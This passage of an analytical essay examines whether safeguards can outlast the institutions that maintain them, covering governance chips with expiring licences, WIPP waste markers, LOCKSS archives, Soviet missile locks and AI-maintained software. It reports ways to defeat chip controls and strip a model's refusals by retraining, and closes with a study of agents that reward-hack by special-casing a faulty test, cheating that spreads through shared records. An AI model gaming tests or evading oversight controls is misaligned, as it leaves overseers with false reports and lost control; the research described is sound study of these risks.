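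Members could also use their power over membership to shrink the group. Five of the seven could expel the other two and reduce the requirement to three signatures out of five. Three of those five could then expel the remaining two. Both steps would be valid, and together they would give three countries control of the chips in all seven.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some kinds of update than for others. Requiring six signatures to change the membership would make it much harder to expel members, but losing only two members would then make it impossible to replace them. A designer could instead have the chips lower the requirement if no valid update arrived for a year, but any group large enough to block updates could then wait a year and take over. No setting seems to help the survivors of a collapse without also helping people who want to cause one.

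### Rules that limit later rules

Dalrymple also wants members to be able to sign updates that irreversibly restrict what later updates may do. They might, for example, rule out ever making the chips report their owners' activities. Of all the arrangements, this one depends least on the members' survival, because even a hostile government that inherited every key couldn't remove the restriction.

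Petrie and colleagues think that permanently ruling out certain changes to the chips' rules is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to write a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, and get it right the first time. They would also need a definition of "backdoor" or "reporting to the authorities" precise enough for a machine to apply to any future program. Even if they managed this, the people with power over the rules might not give it up. A permanent ban could also do harm. If the members had permanently ruled out location reports and thieves then took 10,000 chips, the members could not authorize location reports to find them, even if every member signed.

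Aarne and Petrie describe a simpler version, a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. Designers could do this by making updates optional, since owners would have no reason to install one that restricted them further. The original limits would need no institution to defend them, but nobody could make owners install security fixes either.

### A licence that expires after 90 days

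Some designs would require a chip to have a current licence to run at all. An expiring licence is more reliable than an order to stop, because an owner can block the order by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it from radio signals.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would generate a random number and send it to the licensor, which would sign a licence for that number. The circuit would check the signature and add a certain number of operations to its allowance. When the allowance reached zero, the circuit would block the part of the chip it controlled. An attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the rest of the chip. Fitting 10,000 of them would take up only about half a per cent of an H100.

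Suppose a million chips have licences that last 90 days, with renewals spread evenly over the period, and the licensor suddenly disappears. About 11,000 chips would stop working each day, so a third would be out of use by day 30 and all of them by day 90.

In Petrie's design, the chips would stop sooner. The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a power cut in the first week would disable every chip it affected. The licensor also couldn't sign licences in advance and leave them in a safe, as IANA's staff did with nine months of signatures in 2020, because each licence has to match a random number that the chip has just produced. A licensor that knew it was closing could grant a very large final allowance, but that would last only until the next restart. Petrie would permanently wire into each chip the public keys that match the licensor's secret keys. If every copy of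 the secret keys were lost, the chips would never run again, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

Owners would resist if their chips stopped working because the licensor had disappeared. If chips cost $30,000 each, a data centre with 100,000 of them would have $3 billion of idle equipment. Petrie mainly had in mind an attacker running a secret project with about $1 billion to spend. The owners could spend more than that and wouldn't have to hide. Hospitals and banks that depended on the chips would support them, and a government that used to prosecute tampering might order the manufacturer to help with it.

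Chips that failed open would avoid the shutdown, but would be unrestricted from day 90. They would also provide little protection while the licensor was still in business, because an owner could unlock them by not collecting licences for three months.

The third possibility is that chips keep enforcing the last rules they received. Everyone's equipment would keep working, so there would be much less pressure to break the lock. But nobody could correct the rules. Suppose they cap the computation in a training run, and developers learn to get the same results from half as much computation each year. After five years, a run just below the cap would achieve what used to take 32 times as much, so the cap would no longer be effective. It might also block harmless work that the rule-makers hadn't foreseen, and any flaw in the software would be permanent.

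### Softer ways to fail

One compromise between these outcomes is a scheme from the research organisation RAND, described by Ansari, in which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A data centre with 100,000 chips could do the work of 1,000. That might keep a few essential services going, but the owner would still have a strong motive to break the lock.

Petrie and colleagues suggest giving chips a permanent set of basic rules to fall back on. Small groups of chips could run anything, but larger groups could run only programs that the authorities had already signed as safe. A hospital could keep using an approved model after the licensor had gone, but nobody could train a powerful new one. This looks like the best way to handle the loss of a licensor, because most owners could keep working and only those who wanted to train large models would have much reason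 to attack the chips.

Such a fallback would be hard to build, though. Nobody could reliably fix a mistake in the basic rules later, and somebody might discover a dangerous use for an approved model years after its approval could no longer be revoked. Aarne and Petrie think early versions of the technology would probably have to do without the fallback.

Owners could also bind themselves for a fixed term. Under what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, a company would choose a rule and an end date, and could not remove the rule before then. Other parties could verify the commitment by attestation. A three-year commitment would need no licensor and would last the full three years even if every party to the agreement collapsed in the first month, provided the enclosure and its clock kept working. The drawback is that the company could choose not to renew it.

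### Why old chips matter less each year

Even unbreakable rules apply only to the chips that enforce them. Suppose every AI chip in the world enforces the rules on the day the agreement collapses, and manufacturers then stop including guarantee processors in new chips. If total computing power doubles annually and no old chips wear out, the share of computing power governed by the rules falls to 50 per cent after one year, 25 per cent after two and about 3 per cent after five. If computing power triples each year, the share after five years is 0.4 per cent.

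Manufacturers would have little reason to keep building these safeguards into their chips. Petrie and Aarne aim for an added cost of 1 or 2 per cent, and think 5 per cent might be acceptable if regulations required it. That is cheap for a safeguard, but few customers would pay anything extra for a chip that restricts them once the law no longer required one.

The assumption that governed chips start with a 100 per cent share is also optimistic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use in the most advanced AI development. Gomes points out that they would meanwhile run with few guarantees or none. An agreement could easily collapse before governed chips were in the majority. If they had reached 40 per cent by then, their share five years later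 would be little more than 1 per cent.

The old chips would still enforce their rules, but people who wanted to break the rules would buy new chips that didn't enforce them. A country with its own chip factories could make such chips while the agreement was still in force. Aarne and Petrie accept that nothing in the existing chips could prevent this, though they expect the switch to be slow enough for other countries to react.

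### Batteries, seals and inspectors

The chips would also age. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that can't be reopened, so a technician couldn't replace a failed part or a flat battery. They suggest including spare chips to allow for a few failures.

The battery is a particular problem because it powers the tamper sensors. If the sensors simply stopped when it ran out, someone could open the case without setting off the destruction mechanism. The 2024 memo suggested making a loss of power trigger the mechanism instead, but a chip could then destroy itself because its battery was old. Designers have to choose between these designs in advance, and after the agreement's collapse there may be nobody left to supply new batteries.

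If attackers extracted the secret keys from some devices, they could forge attestations that looked genuine, so somebody would have to revoke those keys and probably replace the hardware.

The memo expressed the hope that the chips would make registers of owners and human inspections unnecessary. By the following year, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions would need both, because nobody could justify completely trusting an enclosure that hadn't been widely used. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, inspectors would visit data centres at random to check that the registered owners still had their chips and hadn't tampered with them. They would also visit chip factories to look for unregistered production. Each major bloc might keep a representative in the factories that made the guarantee processors.

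Staff would also test about one finished device in every thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, these tests would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

Ansari considers physical inspection feasible with existing technology, but labour-intensive. It needs a budget, trained staff and permission to enter other countries' buildings, all of which would probably disappear with the agreement. A broken seal would still show that somebody had opened a case, but there might be no inspectors left to check it.

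### Would a few years be enough?

Supporters of these chips don't claim the locks would last for ever. Ansari argues that tamper resistance is useful if it makes evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leaves evidence when a government tries to evade the rules. A national laboratory could probably open one chip and alter its circuits, but doing the same to thousands would be implausibly expensive.

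Aarne and Petrie add that it may be enough to govern the most advanced AI at any given time. Others will eventually get the same abilities from less computation, but by then the leading developers should have better models, which they can use to build defences. On this view, even a delay of a few years is valuable. Rules in the chips would also prevent an agreement from collapsing suddenly, because a country that withdrew couldn't immediately use its existing data centres for a forbidden project, which would give its rivals time to respond or negotiate.

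This is a good argument for using the chips to get through a temporary breakdown, but it is weaker if the institutions don't come back. Evidence of tampering deters a government only if another government will look for it and respond. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software would also let an attacker avoid the expense of altering chips one at a time, since one attack would work on every device and nobody would be left to sign a fix. Dalrymple thinks formal verification could eliminate exploitable flaws from the software, but is less confident about protecting the hardware from physical attack.

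The reply about the most advanced AI depends on someone continuing to make governed chips. If production stopped, countries took three years to set up a successor, and the world's computing power doubled each year, the new body would inherit rules that covered an eighth of that power. The body would need enough of the old members' keys to change even those rules, and manufacturers might need another one to four years to put guarantee processors back into their designs.

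## Has anyone built a protection meant to work without its keepers?

Of nuclear waste sites, digital archives and the locks on Soviet missiles, only the waste sites come close to working without keepers, and even they need a lot of human work. Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for longer than any government has lasted, so the people who bury it have to plan for a time when nobody is looking after it. Librarians face a milder version of the problem when they store digital files for decades. Soviet military planners hadn't prepared for the breakup of their country in 1991, after which the locks on its nuclear missiles in Ukraine had to keep working in a foreign state.

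### The hundred-year rule

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico takes waste from the US nuclear weapons programme, mostly clothing, tools, rags and sludge contaminated with plutonium. The Department of Energy runs it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides every five years whether it still meets the rules for such sites (40 CFR Part 191).

Those rules divide the controls used after a site closes into active ones, such as guards and repairs, and passive ones, such as markers and archives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* (2006), the department should maintain active controls for as long as practicable. But when it calculates how much radioactive material might escape over 10,000 years, it can't count on them for more than 100 years after disposal. In effect, this limit stops designers from making up for a bad site by promising to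 guard it forever. It doesn't imply that the government will collapse within a century.

Most of the protection therefore has to come from the ground. According to EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022), the waste is about 655 metres down in an ancient layer of salt. Salt under pressure flows very slowly, so it will eventually close around the waste and seal it in. This protection needs no upkeep and improves with age, which is hard to say of any AI safeguard.

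The rules also require engineered barriers, in case the designers have misjudged the rock. Designers should avoid places with valuable minerals, since those would give people a reason to drill. The area around WIPP has potash, oil and gas, but the rules allow such a site if its advantages make up for the greater chance of disturbance.

The salt at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant can't seal in the waste until the site has closed. In February 2014 a radioactive release contaminated the southern end of the site, and the Department of Energy stopped bringing in waste for nearly three years. It later abandoned one storage area as unsafe and blocked access to several others with salt and steel.

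### Markers for 10,000 years

Wagner (2015), in *Risk Considerations for WIPP Passive Institutional Controls*, recalls that the project's staff thought only human intrusion could plausibly cause a serious release. For example, a company looking for oil in the year 5000 might drill through the waste without knowing it was there. In the early 1990s the project asked panels of experts how to warn such people. The markers panel included astronomers, a linguist, an anthropologist and an artist (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993, *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*).

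The department based its design on their advice. EPA's *Passive Institutional Controls* (1998) describes a huge earth bank around the area above the waste, with magnets and radar reflectors inside it so that survey aircraft would detect something odd. Granite monuments would carry warnings in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo. An open-air information centre and two buried rooms would hold more detailed messages. The information centre would mention only one of these rooms, to reduce the chance that anyone would disturb the other.

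The department estimated how long each part would last by comparing it with something ancient.

| Part of the system | Design | Estimated life | Ancient comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth bank | 10 metres high, 874 metres long | At least 5,000 years | The banks at Stonehenge |
| Monuments | 48, each weighing about 95 tonnes | At least 4,000 years | Stonehenge, where 18 of a ring of 30 stones remain |
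| Buried rooms | Two, made of granite slabs | At least 4,500 years | The Egyptian pyramids |
| Small buried markers | Several thousand, in granite, fired clay and aluminium oxide | At least 3,700 to 5,000 years | Mesopotamian clay tablets |
| Paper records | Copies in many archives | At least 4,000 years | Egyptian papyrus |
| Messages in English | On the stones and in the records | Readable for at least 1,000 years | *Beowulf*, which scholars can still read |

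The EPA acknowledged that these comparisons have a weakness, because nobody knows how many ancient markers didn't survive. Stonehenge proves that a stone monument can last 4,000 years, but not that one probably will. By the department's own figures, the granite could also last 3,000 years longer than people's ability to read the English on it.

Nobody has built the markers yet. The department doesn't have to submit a final plan until its last application before WIPP closes. It originally proposed testing materials and messages until about 100 years after closure and only then installing the markers, just when the rules no longer allow planners to assume that anyone will be there. Under that proposal, a warning system meant to work without keepers would depend on people a century after closure remembering to build it and having the money.

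### Would the markers work?

In *As Permanent as Practicable*, Klein, Van Luik and Patterson (2016) report that parts of the design are no longer feasible. Salt turned out to be unsuitable for the core of the bank, and no remaining quarry could produce such large pieces of granite.

They also looked at what people do to markers. In 1961 the US government set off an underground nuclear explosion less than 30 miles from WIPP, and a monument was later put up at the site. By 2015 the monument was missing a plaque and had more than a dozen bullet holes, and cattle had moved it by scratching themselves against it. Vandals had also damaged two granite markers at the burial site of early reactors near Chicago, even though the site is in a protected forest. All this happened within a few generations, while people could still read the language on the markers.

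Their one encouraging example is the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, which has a stone inscribed with a tsunami warning. Schools taught children what it meant, and the village survived the tsunami of 2011. But the stone was put up after a tsunami in 1933, so its success covers about 80 years and depended on people repeating the message. Klein and colleagues suggest designing markers for 1,000 years and letting later generations decide whether to renew them. Two of the three worked for the department that would have to pay for the markers, which gives them a reason to prefer a modest goal, but the bullet holes are good evidence for that goal.

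A marker might even attract intruders. Trauth and colleagues assumed that people who knew what was in the ground, and how dangerous it was, wouldn't dig it up. But the EPA pointed out that people can understand a warning and still ignore it, so it expected markers to prevent only accidental intrusion. Archaeologists are a particular worry because they look for things like a giant bank full of carved granite. The pyramids' stones have lasted about 4,500 years, but robbers emptied most of the tombs in ancient times. The WIPP design at least uses cheap materials, so there would be little to steal.

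The department asked the EPA to accept that markers and records would make intrusion 99 per cent less likely for the first 700 years. The EPA refused because the department hadn't used a formal panel of experts to estimate the figure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Passive institutional controls* in any case limits the assumed reduction to several hundred years and forbids assuming that markers will prevent all intrusion.

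As a result, WIPP's safety calculations include no benefit from the markers. According to Wagner, the site shouldn't pose a significant risk even if people accidentally drill into it several times. He suspects that quarrying and moving so much stone might harm more people than the markers would save, but he hasn't measured either risk and wants an analysis, not an end to the markers. The design's main strength is that most of the protection remains even if everyone ignores the warnings or nobody ever puts them up.

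### How quickly digital records disappear

Digital records, unlike nuclear waste, have to stay within people's reach, and they disappear quickly if nobody looks after them. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tested a random sample of just under a million web pages that had existed at some time between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of the pages were gone, as were 38 per cent of those from 2013.

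The true loss is probably larger, because the researchers counted a page as missing only if it returned one of nine error codes that clearly meant it no longer existed. A page whose owner had replaced all the text still counted as available. Nearly two-thirds of the missing pages came from working websites whose owners were still operating but had deleted or moved the page.

Archives recover some of this. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. The library's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that it had copies of about 38 per cent of the missing pages from 2013. Of all 5.4 million addresses that Pew had collected, including links from news sites and Wikipedia, about one in ten had disappeared from both the web and the Wayback Machine. That is much better than one in four, but much of the web's history then depends on one charity.

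Academic articles ought to do better, since researchers need to check one another's sources. Most have a DOI, a permanent identifier that can be redirected if an article's address changes. If a publisher closes, an archive can release its copy and the DOI can point there, provided that a copy was stored. Eve (2024), in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, checked a random sample of 7,438,037 DOIs against the records of several large archives. About 58 per cent of the works were in at least one archive, and 28 per cent seemed to be in none. He excluded the rest, for example because they were too new. Almost a third of the remaining works had no archived copy that he could find. Some may be safe elsewhere, since he didn't check university repositories or the French National Library's collection.

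An archive may have a perfect copy of a file that nobody can read because no working program can open its old format. In a 2024 article for the London School of Economics (LSE), Eve describes preservation as an ongoing activity that needs constant reinvestment, not a one-time deposit. Similarly, a library that stored an AI model's weights without a single error would still need the right software and suitable chips to run the model.

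### How libraries repair one another's copies

The most relevant system for AI safeguards is LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"). Each library in a LOCKSS network runs a cheap computer with its own copies of journals. Disks fail and files get damaged, so the computers regularly compare their copies. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, by Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, explains how they do this.

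About every three months, a library's computer holds a poll on each of its files. It randomly picks other libraries that have the same file and sends each a new random number. Each library combines the number with its own copy and returns a hash of the result. Because the number is new every time, a library that has lost its copy can't reuse an old hash.

A poll usually needs at least ten votes. If eight of the ten don't match the copy held by the library that called the poll, that library's computer treats its copy as damaged, replaces the damaged part from one of the other libraries, and checks again. If eight match, it does nothing. If the vote splits five to five, the result doesn't show which version is right, so the computer alerts a human.

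The designers expected attackers as well as faulty disks, since a government or company might want to censor or rewrite an article. In an earlier version, about 50 hostile computers could stop a network of 1,000 from checking its files. The newer design limits how many requests a computer will accept and makes the sender do at least as much work as the recipient. In simulations, an attacker had to cut off most of the network for months to do serious damage.

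LOCKSS also does not rely on a root key. Publishers could sign their articles for libraries to check, but Giuli and colleagues thought it unwise to assume that the keys would stay secret and the cryptography unbroken for decades. Their caution looks justified after the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

So far the system has lasted well. About 80 libraries were using it soon after its release in 2004, and LOCKSS lists 80 in its main network today, with 13,200 journals and other serials. But it needs staff to answer the alarms and replace old computers. The collection lasts because lost copies are replaced, as with the shares of a split key, and a computer can't replace them unless other libraries are still taking part.

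### What happened when members left

MetaArchive, the first private LOCKSS network, was founded in 2004 to help libraries and museums protect their own digital collections. Members stored copies of one another's files on three continents, so no single fire or bankruptcy could destroy a collection. The network closed on 31 March 2025 because it was short of money.

In 2023 MetaArchive's members agreed on a minimum reserve, enough to pay for an orderly closure. *PLN Futures Panel*, a transcript of MetaArchive's last community call, reports that the reserve was $20,000 below that minimum at the start of 2024. At about the same time Educopia, the non-profit organisation that hosted the network, began requiring every group it hosted to pay for a full-time employee instead of a half-time one. MetaArchive had hoped for a grant of $250,000 over three years, but two more members left, and its projections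 suggested it would probably have to close even with the grant (MetaArchive, 2024).

The members' files seem to have been safe throughout. According to MetaArchive (2024), other LOCKSS networks agreed to take many of the members. The Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, for instance, joined a network based in Alabama. Educopia's *MetaArchive Cooperative* says the remaining files went back to their owners or into a temporary network called the Dandelion Archive.

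MetaArchive closed about as well as an institution can, and it took a year of planning, a team from three organisations and members who kept paying their fees. If it had spent its reserve trying to survive, there might have been nobody to move the files. AI companies could do the same by setting aside enough money to hand over their safeguards before their funds run out. That would be difficult for a company spending investors' money quickly to compete with its rivals, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

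### The Soviet weapons in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, along with thousands of smaller weapons. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but it couldn't simply use the missiles because they had electronic locks and the military command in Moscow kept the codes.

The locks prevented a quick launch by anyone who lacked the codes, whether a rogue officer or the new Ukrainian government. Ukraine could still keep the weapons, take them apart for their nuclear material, or try to replace the locks with its own. It had the engineers for this work, since its factories had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles and their guidance systems. By a commonly quoted estimate, Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full control.

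The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996, about four and a half years after the Soviet collapse. That is three times the upper estimate, so the locks alone can't explain why Ukraine never used or took over the weapons; its leaders chose not to try.

Ukraine agreed in May 1992 to give up nuclear weapons, partly because the warheads needed regular servicing from Russian specialists. Replacing that industry would have been very expensive for a country in an economic crisis. Ukraine also wanted recognition and aid from the West. In January 1994 it settled the terms with Russia and the United States. Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the US helped pay to dismantle the missiles. Thousands of officers had continued to guard the weapons while the Russian and Ukrainian governments argued over which of them the officers served.

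In December 1994 the US, Britain and Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory, a step it couldn't easily reverse, in exchange for a promise that depended on the other countries' goodwill.

This is encouraging evidence that a lock can hold for a time after a state collapses, but it is weaker evidence that a lock would hold without keepers, because Russia inherited the codes and the specialists within days. If an AI developer failed and no successor had its keys, nobody could take over as Russia did. A government or company that had acquired the developer's chips might also want to break the locks much more than Ukraine did.

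### Salt doesn't look for a way out

The salt at WIPP will flow at the same speed no matter how much someone wants the plutonium. Engineers can measure that flow and calculate roughly what the salt will do in 1,000 years. An attacker who can't get past an AI safeguard tries something else, tells others what worked, and may have a better AI to help next year. Nobody can use the safeguard's strength at release to forecast how attacks will change.

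The waste rules are hard to apply to AI, where the main concern is people who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The EPA meant the markers only to warn people who might drill by accident, because it didn't think a sign could stop someone determined. Defeating an AI safeguard is also much easier than reaching WIPP's waste, which takes a drilling rig and a hole 655 metres deep that people nearby would probably notice. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can try thousands of attacks on a home computer and lose almost nothing when one fails.

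The waste site is safer because the dangerous material is hard to reach and not worth much to most people. The closest equivalent in AI is leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, though people with the right data can put it back. A developer about to close could also delete the weights of its most dangerous model. Deletion needs no upkeep, as long as nobody else has a copy.

### Keeping a rule and enforcing it

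When the Department of Energy estimated how long its protections at WIPP would last, it included the legal restrictions on using the land. It argued that these should be effective for as long as the paper recording them survived. But a surviving record can't stop a drilling company if the government that imposed the restrictions no longer exists to enforce them. The department itself noted that a future government might open the land to exploration. Similarly, the October 2023 US executive order on AI survives in archives, but developers no longer have to obey it.

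Preserving software doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Suppose ten libraries used LOCKSS to preserve a school chatbot's filter, including its program and the instructions for running it. They might still have perfect copies in 2056, but the filter would protect pupils only if a school installed it, sent every answer through it and left it on even when it became annoying. A stored description of an AI system's proper goals would have the same limitation.

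LOCKSS works because every library wants its copy to be right. If a disk error damaged one school's filter, the system could repair it from the other copies. But if the school had removed the filter on purpose, its computer would not take part in the polls, and the system could not force the school to restore it.

The polling could even get in the way of upkeep. If an engineer updated one library's copy of the filter to recognise a new slur, the other nine would outvote it at the next poll, and the computer would restore the old version. To avoid this, the libraries would need a way to agree that a change was an improvement, and somebody they trusted to make that judgment.

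Trained refusals are better in one respect, because the model file contains both the rule and its enforcement. But anyone who has the file can retrain the model to remove the refusals, even if a library keeps a perfect copy of the original.

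## Could AI systems take over the maintenance?

A preserved filter still needs maintainers, but they might be AI systems instead of people. AI systems wouldn't retire or change jobs, and a fresh copy could replace any that broke down. A safeguard could then still have maintainers after losing its company and its volunteers.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest argument that AI systems could take over the maintenance. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. One of its examples is a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which would be a safeguard on a very large scale.

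### How an AI institution could last

The institution needs a record of its goal, but written rules leave too much out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store an AI system that had learned in detail what the founders wanted, and run it whenever a hard case arose.

The stored system could last because computers can correct errors in digital records. Suppose a computer keeps several copies of each bit (a single 0 or 1), and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong when the computer next compares them. The majority is then wrong in about one in 3,400 comparisons with three copies, one in 100,000 with five, and one in 3 million with seven. These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world, much as libraries do with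 journals. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

AI staff would do all the institution's essential work, replacing human staff who have ambitions of their own. This matters because a coup succeeds when soldiers join it or stand aside. An institution could test its AI staff in thousands of simulated crises before trusting them with a real one. AI staff also wouldn't die, which would avoid struggles over succession. That may help less than it seems, since Forethought mentions an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

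Even with perfect error correction, an AI system's goals could change as it learns, just as a person's might after reading a persuasive book. This is called value drift, and nobody knows how common it would be in AGI. Forethought suggests several ways to limit it. The institution could frequently reset its AI workers to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order, and follow the majority. If some idea kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could keep them away from it. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology.

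The last step of the argument is defence, and it assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself. The institution could then use AI to watch anyone who might threaten it. In 2022, renting computing hardware that by some estimates roughly matched a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and prices have usually fallen quickly. Forethought concludes that even one AI watcher per person would eventually be affordable, though much less surveillance might be enough.

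### What the argument leaves open

The storage and defence steps seem solid to Forethought, but it is less sure about the staff and their goals. The whole argument depends on somebody solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Solving an easier version might be enough, because the staff need only be about as capable as humans, and a dominant institution could ban faster, unaligned rivals. But nobody had a solution in 2023, and current methods are still imperfect.

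The argument is also about "feasibility as opposed to likelihood". It is meant to show only that powerful people could build such an institution if they wanted to.

It also doesn't describe a safeguard that needs no institution. The AI staff would still have to run computers, produce energy, settle disputes and keep order, so the upkeep would continue with different workers. The maintainers of a school chatbot's filter would be in a much weaker position, because they would have no army and would depend on companies and laws they didn't control. They could still have error correction, scattered copies and resets.

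### Can AI repair software?

Some of the maintenance is already within reach for AI systems. In DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, they found real flaws in open-source software, and the contest also tested whether they could fix what they found. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They submitted a repair in 45 minutes on average.

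The final is especially relevant because the teams couldn't touch their systems while it ran. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by researchers who include members of the winning team, reports that the final lasted about 143 hours. Each system had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for the use of AI models. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through. Another produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, then ran out of computing resources and crashed. The winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic methods would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

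An engineer could presumably have restarted a stalled system, but a safeguard that had outlasted its institution would have no engineer. Six days is also a very short test for something that might have to run for thirty years.

Another problem was that some repairs only looked right. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested how well ten combinations of AI model and software tool could repair the contest's 63 flaws. Automatic checks tested whether each repaired program still passed its tests and no longer crashed, and then people read the repairs. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 flaws, up from 33 for a leading tool the year before. But about a fifth of its repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. A typical mistake was to give a program more memory when the fault was an error in calculating how much it needed.

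If a filter needed ten repairs a year and a fifth were wrong, it would accumulate about two bad repairs each year, with nobody to notice them. A majority vote could help. If nine maintainers were each wrong a fifth of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

Team Atlanta's results suggest that the mistakes aren't independent. Its reviewers found that 145 of 630 attempted repairs had passed the checks but were wrong. These wrong repairs were concentrated in 34 of the 63 flaws, whereas about 58 flaws would have had at least one if they had been spread at random. Many of the systems therefore failed on the same flaws, partly because the ten combinations used only five models between them. The team got better results by asking another AI to choose among several candidate repairs, but using more than three candidates didn't reliably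 help.

Researchers disagree about how well AI models make harder repairs. For the password company 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models on six complex flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) reports that the models fully succeeded only 26 per cent of the time when a repair needed substantial changes in several places. But a later review, published by the security company Trail of Bits, found that some of the instructions required the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. It calculated that 86 per cent of the repairs blocked the attack the researchers had supplied. Blocking one known attack is a much lower standard than removing the flaw, so both figures could be right.

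### From a repair to years of maintenance

Each maintenance change also has to work with all the earlier ones. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested models on long sequences of changes to the same program and found that they broke working features more often as the sequence went on. Tests can miss problems that matter to a project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers' approval rate for AI-written changes was about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the changes passed an automatic test, after adjusting for the maintainers' rejection of some human-written changes.

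People still do most of this work. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that human developers performed about 83 per cent of the maintenance on files that AI had written. These studies date from the first half of 2026, and newer models would probably do better. But people's share of the work also depends on what they allow AI to do. Popular open-source projects generally accept AI-assisted code but largely forbid agents that act on their own, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026).

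Even a correct repair has to reach users. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects through its programme for finding flaws with AI and knew of only 97 repairs, according to figures on the security mailing-list site Openwall (2026). Some reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on them, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also describes checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck.

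Google has begun sending projects a finished repair along with the report. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), an AI agent writes the repair, automatic tests check it, and for now a Google engineer also reviews it. This should greatly help overworked maintainers. But an abandoned project has nobody to accept the repair, unless an AI maintainer also has permission to publish new versions. If that AI has the signing key, every user's software will install its repairs whether they are good or bad.

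Updates to a filter's judgments are harder to test than repairs. An AI maintainer might learn new slurs far faster than a company that retrains its classifier twice a year, but if its judgment gradually became too strict or too lenient, there would be no crash to reveal the problem.

### Agents that copied one another's cheating

An AI institution would have many agents that read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what can go wrong in such a group in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent.

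Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told them not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular ones, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the problem. Agents that cheated wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

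When agents in Vaid's experiment worked alone, only 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, which an automatic system labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated, apparently because they had been told, in a single sentence, that code which passed would be accepted. Once an accepted cheat was in the record, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

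Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. The record had shown them a method that worked, even though it was labelled as rejected.

The cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Over the next few rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the others cheated only 2 per cent of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats reached only 12 per cent.

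This is a problem for the plan in *AGI and Lock-in*, because the agents' weights never changed, so there was nothing for error correction to repair. A majority vote might have made matters worse, since nearly every agent would have voted to cheat once one cheat had been accepted. Voting removes random mistakes, but these agents were all making the same mistake because they had seen the same record. A careful institution would have its agents decide separately, before they could see the others' votes.

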